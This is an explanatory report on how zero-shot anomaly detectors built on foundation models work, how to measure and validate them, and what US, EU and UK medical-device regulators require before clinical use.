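# Validating zero-shot anomaly detectors before clinical and safety-critical use

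## How zero-shot anomaly detectors work and what validation has to show

Anomaly detection means picking out images, parts or signals that depart from what is normal. Developers usually build a detector by collecting hundreds or thousands of pictures of good parts or healthy organs, fitting a model to them, and treating whatever deviates as suspect. A zero-shot anomaly detector instead scores how abnormal an input is without training on examples from the target product, organ or machine. It usually does this by reusing a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data for use in many tasks.

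Zero-shot detection is attractive when a factory has just started making a new part, or when privacy rules keep developers from getting patient scans. But nobody has checked the detector on the parts or scans it will inspect, and someone has to do that before a hospital or an aircraft maintenance shop relies on it.

### From an image to a flag

Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau (2026), in *RADIOlogy*, put CT slices of the head and photographs of machined metal parts through the same detector. It resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels and passes it to a pretrained image encoder, which divides it into a grid of 28 by 28 patches. The encoder produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each patch and one more for the whole image. A matching text encoder turns short phrases into vectors of the same length. The encoders were trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors, so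 the vector for a picture of a cracked plate should be closer to the one for "damaged plate" than to the one for "flawless plate".

For the metal part, the normal phrases combine the part's name with words such as "flawless", and the abnormal phrases combine it with words such as "damaged". For the scan, the abnormal phrases use "with a lesion" or "diseased". The detector averages each set of phrases into a single vector. The anomaly score is the image's similarity to the abnormal vector minus its similarity to the normal one. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the image for a radiologist or inspector to review; otherwise the image passes.

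The detector is the same in the hospital and the factory except for the words it is given and a small setting for masking out the background, but its results differ a good deal. Figueira and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.980 on HeadCT, a public set of head CT images, and 0.770 on MPDD, a set of images of metal parts. AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance.

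The recipe is a few years old. Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *WinCLIP*, worked it out for CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions on the web. Write *a* for the cosine similarity between the image vector and the abnormal text vector, and *n* for the similarity to the normal one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A softmax then turns the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1:

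score = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(n/τ))

The temperature, τ, controls how much the score changes with small differences between the two similarities. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a/τ) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − n)/τ)), so for a given τ the score depends only on the gap between them. If *a* is 0.24 and *n* is 0.22, the score is 0.88 with τ at 0.01 and 0.60 with τ at 0.05. The detector ranks images in the same order either way. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean an 88% chance of a defect.

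Locating a defect is harder than detecting one, because CLIP learned to match captions to whole images. Jeong and colleagues slide small windows across the picture, score each window separately and combine the scores into a map. Scoring CLIP's own patch vectors directly is simpler but works poorly. On MVTec AD, a standard benchmark of industrial products and materials, Figueira and colleagues found that one CLIP model ranked whole images well (AUROC 0.882), but its raw patch scores separated defective from normal pixels worse than chance (0.347). A detector can therefore be right that a part is defective but point at the wrong place, so anyone who wants to show operators a heat map also has to validate the locations it marks.

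The wording of the phrases matters too. When Figueira and colleagues replaced the industrial phrases with clinical ones, their detector's AUROC on HeadCT rose from 0.927 to 0.980. The same kind of swap lowered WinCLIP's from 0.837 to 0.773. Image preparation also affects results. On one dataset of long, thin images, cutting each picture into square bands instead of squashing it raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.975. Validation therefore has to cover the whole chain of encoder, phrases and preprocessing, because evidence for one version may not hold after a change that looks cosmetic.

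### Auxiliary training and direct questions

The two detectors above are training-free. They leave the pretrained model unchanged and separate normal from abnormal using only a list of phrases. A second family adds training on an auxiliary dataset of labelled anomalies from a source other than the target.

*AnomalyCLIP* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) argues that CLIP mostly learned what an object is, and much less about its condition. The method keeps CLIP frozen and replaces the hand-written phrases with two learned ones. Each is a string of adjustable vectors followed by "object" in the normal phrase and "damaged object" in the abnormal one. The phrases leave out the product's name because a scratch on a nut resembles a scratch on a plate. Training on images with marked defects tunes the vectors, and the same softmax then produces the score.

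How well this carries over depends on the auxiliary data, in ways that are hard to predict. Trained on industrial defects, AnomalyCLIP scored 0.903 on a brain MRI dataset and 0.801 on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. When it was trained on colon polyps instead, its brain MRI score rose to 0.955 and its chest X-ray score fell to 0.709. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to polyps looking like brain tumours and unlike diseased lungs, which seems plausible but was proposed after the fact. Knowing that a detector was trained on medical images therefore gives a buyer little basis for predicting how well it will work on a new organ.

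Text prompts are optional in this family of detectors. *AnomalyVFM* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) uses none at inference. It adapts a purely visual foundation model by training small added modules on 10,000 synthetic pictures of objects, onto which an image generator has painted defects. Its mean AUROC over nine industrial datasets was 0.941. A language model supplied the list of defects to paint ("cracked", "smudged" and so on), so the training covers only the kinds of damage on that list.

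The third approach is to ask a model whether an image shows an anomaly. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tested Clef-flash, a multimodal model that takes an image and a typed question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Lee asked whether the product has a "visible defect, damage, contamination, or any other anomaly". AUROC was 0.924 on MVTec AD but 0.668 on the newer MVTec AD 2, where Lee could not show better-than-chance performance on five of the eight products.

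Other multimodal models reply only in words and boxes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InspectorGPT* that such models give no continuous score, so AUROC does not apply to their answers. Without a score, users also have no threshold to adjust if the model raises too many alarms. Fluent reasoning does not guarantee good detection either. On MMAD, a set of questions about industrial images, Chen and colleagues report that one model fine-tuned to reason about defects was about 20 points better than its base model at describing them, but less accurate at telling normal from anomalous images (64.5% against 70.5%).

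### What "zero-shot" can mean

Researchers use the term "zero-shot" for at least three situations. These differ in what the developer had available, which a buyer needs to know.

In the strictest usage, a zero-shot detector has been given no target images and has not been adapted to the target. Lee uses the term this way, and the request to the model includes only the product's name. But the benchmark images may have been in Clef-flash's training data, which the vendor has not published. Lee looked for signs of prior exposure and found none, but calls the test weak.

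A looser usage of "zero-shot" excludes the target category from training but allows labelled anomalies from the same field. *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that its target categories are new and that its auxiliary training uses image labels and pixel masks. *IQE-CLIP* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains on five medical datasets and tests on a sixth from another organ or imaging method. *MEDIC-AD* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes brain MRI and chest X-rays in its training data, then uses other collections of both in its "zero-shot" test. Because the model has already trained on those organs, it falls outside the definition given at the start when tested on them, even though the datasets are new.

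Some detectors need no fine-tuning but do need a few normal images of the target for comparison. Strictly, this is few-shot detection, though it is easy to mistake "no training required" for "no data required". Other methods instead compare a batch of unlabelled test images with one another, as Ji and colleagues note. A clinic that must judge one patient's scan at a time may not have such a batch.

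Huang and colleagues compiled results that show how much the distinction matters. All figures are AUROCs for telling normal from abnormal images on the same two datasets.

| Detector and the data behind it | Chest X-ray | Retinal scans (OCT17) |
|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP, no target images and no anomaly training | 0.438 | 0.570 |
| IQE-CLIP, labelled anomalies from other medical datasets | 0.661 | 0.914 |
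| WinCLIP, four normal images of the target | 0.700 | 0.979 |

The two WinCLIP rows make the cleanest comparison because the method is broadly the same and the main difference is the use of four normal images. On retinal scans, adding those images improves the detector from close to chance to excellent. A hospital that relied on the 0.979 score but installed the version without reference images would get a detector that performs only about as well as random guessing.

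Validation with reference images supports claims only about sites that can supply such images and have someone confirm that they are normal. A result obtained with labelled data from neighbouring organs applies to the model trained on that data and does not show what the underlying foundation model can do without that training.

If a company trains a foundation model further on labelled examples of the finding it must detect, the result is a fine-tuned detector and is not zero-shot in any of these senses. Such devices are already on the US medical market, and the evidence for them does not transfer to a zero-shot product with the same architecture.

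### The measures

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 are truly abnormal. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

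Someone who receives a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Bayes' formula gives it for any prevalence, the share of cases that are truly abnormal:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 1%, the positive predictive value is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), again 15%. If half the cases were abnormal, as they may well be in a benchmark, the same detector at the same threshold would have a positive predictive value of 95%. A vendor who quotes positive predictive value from an enriched test set, or quotes overall accuracy, therefore gives the buyer very little information about how the detector will perform in routine use. At 1% prevalence, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

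Validation needs to report results on normal and abnormal cases separately. *MedObvious* (2026), a benchmark of basic checks on medical images, does this because a model that scores well on abnormal cases can still be unsafe if it raises false alarms on normal ones.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on the choice of threshold. It measures only how well the scores rank cases, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A model can therefore rank cases well and still classify them poorly. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model tuned on medical data, ranked MRI scans by severity of patient motion better than four other models, with an AUROC of 0.821, but it answered "severe" for 93% of them. Many anomaly-detection papers also report max-F1, which uses the threshold that best balances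 sensitivity against positive predictive value. Finding that threshold requires the right answers for the test cases, so max-F1 describes a best case that users cannot count on achieving.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the parts it gives a 20% chance of being defective are in fact defective. A common measure of calibration error groups cases into bins by stated probability, finds the difference between the average probability and the actual share of defects in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. For Clef-flash on MVTec AD, Lee measured an average difference of 0.392, which is very large, and the stated probabilities were too low for defective images. Making "false" rather than "true" the answer that meant "defective" cut the error to 0.237 but barely changed how the model ranked the images.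 Because the stated probabilities depend this much on the answer format, they cannot serve as risk estimates without local calibration.

The same model's detection rate also depended heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it caught 43.6% of defective parts. A threshold set using thirty normal images raised that to 71.2%, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Lee notes that using those thirty images makes the operating point few-shot. A manufacturer that tunes the alarm this way can no longer call the whole system zero-shot, even though the model never trained on the product.

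### "Abnormal" has no complete list

All these measures require a set of cases with known answers. A set for one named disease can at least sample that disease, but no set can sample the full range of anomalies that a zero-shot detector is meant to catch.

Jeong and colleagues call anomaly detection an ill-posed problem for this reason. Their example is a hole in cloth, which is a defect in ordinary clothing but a feature in distressed fashion. MVTec AD includes metal nuts lying upside down, and an inspector can recognise the fault only by knowing how a nut should lie. A phrase like "damaged metal nut" is of little help because the nut's surface is undamaged.

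A detector's performance can differ sharply between kinds of anomaly on the same products. In Lee's tests on MVTec LOCO AD, a benchmark that separates structural faults (such as scratches or dents) from logical ones (such as a missing or surplus component), Clef-flash had an AUROC of 0.710 for structural faults and 0.466 for logical ones. Adding one sentence that described the normal composition raised the logical figure to 0.705, but at the default threshold the model then flagged good parts almost as often as anomalous ones.

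If a test set contains several kinds of abnormality, the overall sensitivity is a weighted average, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each *s* is the sensitivity to one kind and each *w* is that kind's share of the abnormal cases. A detector that catches 95% of scratches and 20% of missing components has a sensitivity of 87.5% on a test set where 90% of the defects are scratches, but 57.5% on a production line where the two faults are equally common. A kind of fault that is absent from the test set has a weight of zero, so the detector could miss every instance of it without changing the reported figure. The HeadCT result has the same limit. The abnormal scans in that dataset show bleeding, so the AUROC of 0.980 doesn't measure how the detector would rank scans showing a skull fracture or a tumour.

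Larger collections can still contain too few cases of each condition to measure sensitivity precisely. NOVA, which *GAZE* (2026) uses as a test, contains 906 brain MRI examinations covering 281 rare conditions, or about three per condition. If a detector flagged all three cases of a condition, a true sensitivity of only 37% would still be just compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. Current performance on such cases is also modest. *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models score 24.5% to 37.7% on NOVA for locating the abnormality, where a predicted box counts as a hit if it overlaps the true one by 30%. Its own training-free method reaches 43.5%.

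Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because a site can collect its ordinary normal cases and count the false alarms. Sensitivity can be measured only for the kinds of abnormality that someone thought to include and managed to find. A defensible claim therefore lists the kinds tested, with a figure for each where there are enough cases, and presents detection of anything else as a possible but unquantified benefit. Existing safeguards, whether a full human reading or a conventional inspection, have to stay in place for those other abnormalities.

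### The order of validation

Validation starts with the claim made for the detector, which specifies the organ or part, the kinds of abnormality, the user, and the sense in which the detector is zero-shot. The next step is to establish what the medical regulator or inspection authority requires, because this determines what evidence will count. A test set is worth building only after these two steps. It needs a trustworthy reference standard (the method used to decide which cases are truly abnormal) and should avoid the weaknesses of the public benchmarks.

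Once the test set is ready, testers run the detector on data from a new site, scanner, product or machine. They should do this before setting the threshold, because a change of scanner or lighting can shift the scores the threshold is applied to. Once the threshold is fixed, they can predict the number of false alarms and check sensitivity and specificity in subgroups of patients or parts. Trials with clinicians and inspectors come next, because people may overlook a correct flag or trust a wrong one. Those responsible then decide whether the evidence is enough for release. They need a monitoring plan by then, because equipment, suppliers and patients will change afterwards.

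## Stating the intended use and meeting medical regulators' requirements

Medical regulators judge a device against its intended use, the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device does, on whom, and for which user. Changing one sentence of that statement can change the study the manufacturer has to run, even if the software stays the same.

The maker of a zero-shot detector that gives each head CT an anomaly score could offer it as an alert that a scan in the queue may show bleeding. A radiologist will still read every scan, so a missed bleed leaves the patient roughly as well off as without the software. The maker mainly has to show that the alerts are accurate and arrive quickly. If the detector instead marks suspicious regions while the radiologist reads, the marks may draw attention away from something else on the scan, so the maker needs to know whether radiologists read better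 with the marks than without them. The detector could also sign off low-scoring scans as normal without anyone looking at them. No radiologist would then catch its misses, so the maker would need very strong evidence about all the abnormalities that might appear on the scans.

The statement also limits which patients and images the software is intended for. If it covers only adults who have had a CT with contrast dye, evidence from those patients is enough, but the hospital cannot use that evidence to justify running the software on children.

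### US rules for triage, detection and diagnosis software

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 2026 the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from this review.

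The software types below are all in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The regulation that defines each type also sets binding requirements for it, called special controls. The numbers refer to Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR).

| Type of software | What it does | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (892.2080) | Alerts clinicians to time-sensitive scans, without marking a location or removing scans from the reading queue | Effective triage, for example a shorter time to review, and the accuracy of the software alone |
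| Detection (892.2070) | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal while a clinician reads it | Better performance by readers who use the software |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer (892.2060) | Characterises lesions as suspicious for cancer | Better performance by readers who use the software, and the accuracy of the software alone |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings | Better detection or diagnosis by readers who use the software, and the accuracy of the software alone |

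All four types also require a detailed description of the algorithm, a test protocol fixed in advance, and enough cases to estimate performance in each important patient group and image type. The labelling must summarise the tests and state the known limitations.

Triage software is usually the cheapest to test because the manufacturer can run it on stored scans and compare its flags with the reference standard. To show that software improves readers' performance, a manufacturer generally needs a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. Many radiology companies therefore start with triage.

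A zero-shot anomaly detector fits the triage category badly, because triage is for time-sensitive conditions and an anomaly score doesn't separate urgent conditions from harmless ones. A benign cyst, an old healed fracture and a surgical clip all depart from normal anatomy, and a detector that moved all of them up the queue could delay the patient with a fresh bleed. Triage software also isn't allowed to direct the user to a location in the original image, so a maker who wants to show a heat map has to meet the requirements for detection software.

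Software that signs off normal scans without a radiologist fits none of the four types. Triage software has to leave every scan in the queue, and the other types assume that a clinician interprets the image. A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can submit a De Novo request, the US route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. If the FDA grants the request, it usually writes special controls for the new type.

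### The draft guidance on AI devices

Special controls are short and leave many details open, such as how many hospitals should supply the test cases. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) fills in much of the detail for all AI devices. Even in a final version, its recommendations would not be binding, and a manufacturer could meet the requirements in another way.

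The FDA issued the draft on January 7, 2025, and asked for comments by April 7. Finalising it was on the second-priority list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the work plan of the agency's device centre. In October 2026, when the guidance was still a draft, it moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Manufacturers planning a study now would be unwise to ignore the draft, since the FDA says it based the recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI devices.

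The FDA recommends that test cases generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test cases. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The manufacturer should explain how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how much the clinicians who set it disagreed.

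A manufacturer should set success criteria before the study begins. The FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis based on the point estimate alone. If the goal is a sensitivity of 80%, for example, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80%. A detector that catches 17 of 20 abnormal cases has an observed sensitivity of 85%, but the detector would fail because its interval runs from about 62% to 97%.

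The draft also covers software that rejects poor images before analysing them. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as low quality. That app may appear more accurate only because it rejected the difficult cases. The agency recommends counting the rejected images and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

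Several of the FDA's recommendations are particularly hard to meet for zero-shot detectors. If a device uses a pretrained model, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer state which dataset was used for pretraining and how it was obtained. The description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. A company that fine-tunes a foundation model can at least document its own training set. A training-free detector depends entirely on pretraining, often done by another company that keeps its data secret. The manufacturer may then be unable to describe the pretraining data or show that it did not include the test images.

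The FDA also warns against adjusting the model in response to test results. This can happen with a zero-shot detector even without retraining, because rewording the phrases for normal and abnormal images can change AUROC, as it did for Figueira and colleagues on head CT. A manufacturer that tried several lists of phrases on its test set and kept the best would be making this kind of adjustment. The manufacturer needs to fix the phrases, preprocessing and threshold, and record them with a version number, before testing starts.

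Heat maps need their own validation because, according to the FDA, badly designed visual explanations can significantly mislead users. The agency says reader studies typically provide the main evidence of performance for imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions.

Because much of this fits zero-shot detectors poorly, a manufacturer would benefit from discussing its plan with the FDA before collecting cases. The agency offers written feedback and meetings through its Q-Submission Program, which it recommends for new technologies and novel validation methods.

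### Aidoc's test of eleven findings

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, made by the Israeli company Aidoc. The device is built on a foundation model, and its public file, K252970, describes the supporting evidence in unusual detail. The device is triage software under 21 CFR 892.2080 and reads CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in people aged 18 and over. Its predicate was an earlier Aidoc product for detecting aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta's wall.

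The device is not zero-shot. According to the summary released by the FDA (2026), it has modules fine-tuned from a foundation model, and Aidoc trained on images labelled for the presence of each finding. The summary also describes the algorithm as locked, which means that it does not keep learning in use.

The intended use covers eleven findings, and Aidoc tested each separately. For each finding, it assembled 280 scans from six US clinical sites, roughly half with the finding. Three senior board-certified radiologists set the reference standard. Aidoc's main goal was an AUROC above 0.95 for every finding, with secondary goals of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives the results at the default threshold.

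| Finding | AUROC (lower 95% limit) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 (0.997) | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | 0.992 (0.985) | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 (0.986) | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Intestinal ischaemia or pneumatosis | 0.988 (0.975) | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Obstructive renal stone | 0.986 (0.973) | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 (0.952) | 95.5% | 96.0% |
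| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 (0.991) | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 (0.999) | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 0.999 (0.997) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 (0.995) | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 (0.976) | 96.5% | 96.4% |

AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 1.00, sensitivity from 94.0% to 99.3%, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. Aidoc also tested four alternative thresholds for each finding, each favouring either sensitivity or specificity.

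The summary doesn't specify whether the AUROC goal applied to the estimate or to its lower confidence limit. The results met the goal either way, because the lowest limit, 0.952 for small bowel obstruction, is above 0.95. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a sister product for four further findings, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. In the FDA summary for that device, the goal explicitly applies to the lower limit. Aidoc again used 280 scans per finding, and AUROC ranged from 0.989 to 0.999.

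These results are strong, but the test cases differed from the training cases "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data, just from a different period. This is a weaker test than using new sites, as the draft guidance recommends. The study was also retrospective, and about half the cases were positive for each finding, far more than a hospital would see, so the results do not directly predict how many flags will be false.

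Eleven tests of 280 scans each would take 3,080 scans if none were reused, but Aidoc had 1,769, so many scans must have been used in more than one test. For example, a scan showing appendicitis but no broken bones could count as positive in one test and negative in another. Reusing scans this way is a sensible way to save radiologists' time.

Such evidence is also of little use for judging an anomaly detector, because the negative cases can contain other abnormalities. The FDA summary lists cancer, trauma, inflammation and heart disease among the conditions present in them. When Aidoc tested for appendicitis, a scan showing a tumour and a healthy appendix counted as a negative, and the software was correct not to flag it. A detector that claims to find anything abnormal should flag the same scan. Anyone reusing a dataset like this for a zero-shot detector would first have to relabel every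 scan for abnormalities of any kind.

The speed comparison was more lenient than the accuracy tests. Aidoc's new device took 45 seconds on average to notify a clinician, including the time to transfer the scan and send the alert. The predicate's figure was 10.7 seconds, which the FDA summary labels as processing time. The summary treats the two speeds as comparable because both devices alert the clinician within minutes, much sooner than if the scan waited its turn in the queue.

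### Other clearances

The evidence for other recent devices is also tied to named findings. a2z-Omni-Triage flags nine findings on abdomen and pelvis CT, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). Several are defined with a cut-off, such as an aortic aneurysm of at least 5 cm or a "moderate or large" collection of fluid around the lung. A 4 cm aneurysm is abnormal but falls outside the device's claims. The company, a2z Radiology AI, already had clearance for two devices, covering seven and ten findings. It reached 26 findings through three clearances rather than one general claim, and each device's findings had their own definitions and performance tests.

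DeepHealth makes a broader claim for its Chest XRay, which received 510(k) clearance in September 2026. The detection software is built on a foundation model and marks four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), mediastinal and hilar abnormalities, and pleural space abnormalities. The last two are defined by their location in the chest and can include several diseases. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) also reports that a European product uses the same underlying model and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. That volume is evidence of wide use, but it does not measure how many abnormalities the software missed.

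Buyers often cannot tell from a device's public summary whether it uses a foundation model. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, lists 14 devices that use or may use one. As of May 1, 2026, only the summaries for Aidoc's two multi-finding products contained the words "foundation model". For eight of the others, including a2z's first device, Innolitics inferred the use of a foundation model from press releases, research papers or the product's range of functions. Innolitics thinks companies deliberately use familiar terms such as "deep learning" to make it easier to argue equivalence to existing devices.

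The FDA clears a device for the findings in its intended use, and the company needs evidence for those findings whatever architecture the device uses. A vendor of a zero-shot detector therefore misleads buyers by saying that the FDA has "cleared foundation models". The Aidoc clearances cover 15 findings, and the company trained and then tested its software on those findings.

### Has any regulator accepted "abnormal" as a claim?

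None of these US devices is cleared to flag abnormalities in general. DeepHealth's regional categories come closest, but they exclude most abnormalities a chest X-ray can show, including broken ribs.

The nearest European example, ChestLink, is meant to identify normal chest X-rays rather than flag abnormal ones. In 2022 its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The software writes final reports, without a radiologist, on X-rays it classifies as free of abnormalities and sends the rest to a radiologist. To call an X-ray normal, it has to rule out every relevant abnormality, so in practice its claim is open-ended. However, ChestLink is a supervised product trained on labelled chest X-rays, so its certificate is no precedent for a model that has never trained on the organ.

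Only part of the evidence Oxipit had to provide is public. In the EU, a private or public certification organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence. The law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so it doesn't cover ChestLink, which is one class below. Oxipit said at the time that the software had made no clinically relevant errors in its pilots. It also planned to introduce ChestLink at each hospital in stages, starting with an audit of past X-rays, followed by a period in which radiologists checked its reports.

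The best public evidence came later, from Danish researchers. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals, with three thoracic radiologists setting the reference standard. The software classed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as abnormal, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for abnormal X-rays and 93.5% for critical ones.

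ChestLink achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28.0%, so radiologists would still have had to read 92% of all the images. In this hospital sample, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the share radiologists could skip might be larger in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

An open-ended claim may thus be feasible if the detector reports only the cases it scores as most likely to be normal. But the evidence has to cover a broad, realistic mix of abnormalities and show very high sensitivity for all of them. The zero-shot results so far, including AnomalyCLIP's on chest X-rays, fall far short of this standard.

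Testing every condition separately, as Aidoc did, would not be practical for a general claim. Aidoc used about 140 positive cases per finding. Collecting 140 for each of the 281 rare conditions in NOVA would require 39,340 abnormal scans, and for many of these conditions 140 scans may not exist. Regulators would have to accept some form of sampling across conditions, with an explicit statement of which kinds of condition are too rare to measure.

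The FDA has begun to consider products with broader abilities. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". Under the framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. A multimodal model that answers questions about any abnormality might eventually fit such a framework, but the FDA is still consulting on it and no manufacturer can yet obtain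 clearance under it.

Some companies also advertise a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) links to reports of two such designations for chest X-ray software, one for a generative vision-language model. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell the device.

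A maker of a zero-shot detector can still seek clearance today by naming the findings it wants to claim. The special controls require the maker to show how well the device performs on those findings, but not to have trained it on them. The maker would save the cost of labelling training data but not test data, and could not claim that the device detects unexpected findings. The device would also be compared with fine-tuned devices whose AUROC is above 0.97.

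### European requirements

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) has applied since May 26, 2021. Older products can stay on the market for a transitional period under certain conditions, but a new detector must comply from the start.

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body. ChestLink is in class IIb, and a detector for bleeding in the brain could plausibly be in IIb or III, depending on how clinicians would use its output.

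The manufacturer also has to produce a clinical evaluation. The EU guidance MDCG 2020-1 divides the evidence for software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output has a valid link to a clinical condition, that the software calculates this output accurately and reliably, and that the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting.

Device makers can usually establish the clinical link from the medical literature. For example, it is well established that air around the lung on a CT scan indicates a collapsed lung. Establishing the link is much harder for a general anomaly score, because the score measures distance from normal in a model's representation of images, so a metal hip can score higher than an early tumour. The manufacturer would have to show which conditions the score responds to, and this again leads towards a list of named findings.

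Hospitals sometimes want to download a published detector and adapt it themselves. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts health institutions from most of the regulation for devices they make and use in-house. The exemption applies only if the device meets the general safety and performance requirements, the hospital has a suitable quality management system, and the hospital justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital also cannot transfer the device to another legal entity. A hospital that adapts a published detector must therefore still validate it, and takes on much of the manufacturer's role.

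The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds a second set of obligations. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic detectors meet these conditions. Their providers will need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

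For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 of the Act applies these data rules only to the test set. It is doubtful that a training-free detector qualifies, because its foundation model was trained, even if by another company. A cautious manufacturer would document what it can about the pretraining data and put most of its effort into a representative test set.

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Its rules for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed a revision of the MDR that would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Manufacturers should take the date from the current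 consolidated text of the Act, since many published summaries give the original one. The MDR's requirements apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

### The UK position

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement the EU directives that the MDR replaced. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, so some diagnostic software can be in class I, for which the manufacturer declares conformity itself, although the same product would need a notified body in the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to put such software in higher classes. Under transitional rules made in 2023, manufacturers can sell devices in Great Britain until June 30, 2030 if the devices have a valid MDR certificate. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

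A UK hospital should therefore ask which route a detector took to market. Software can reach the British market with either a class I self-declaration or a class IIb certificate, but only the certificate means that an outside body has examined the evidence.

The MHRA is also working on rules for newer kinds of AI. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

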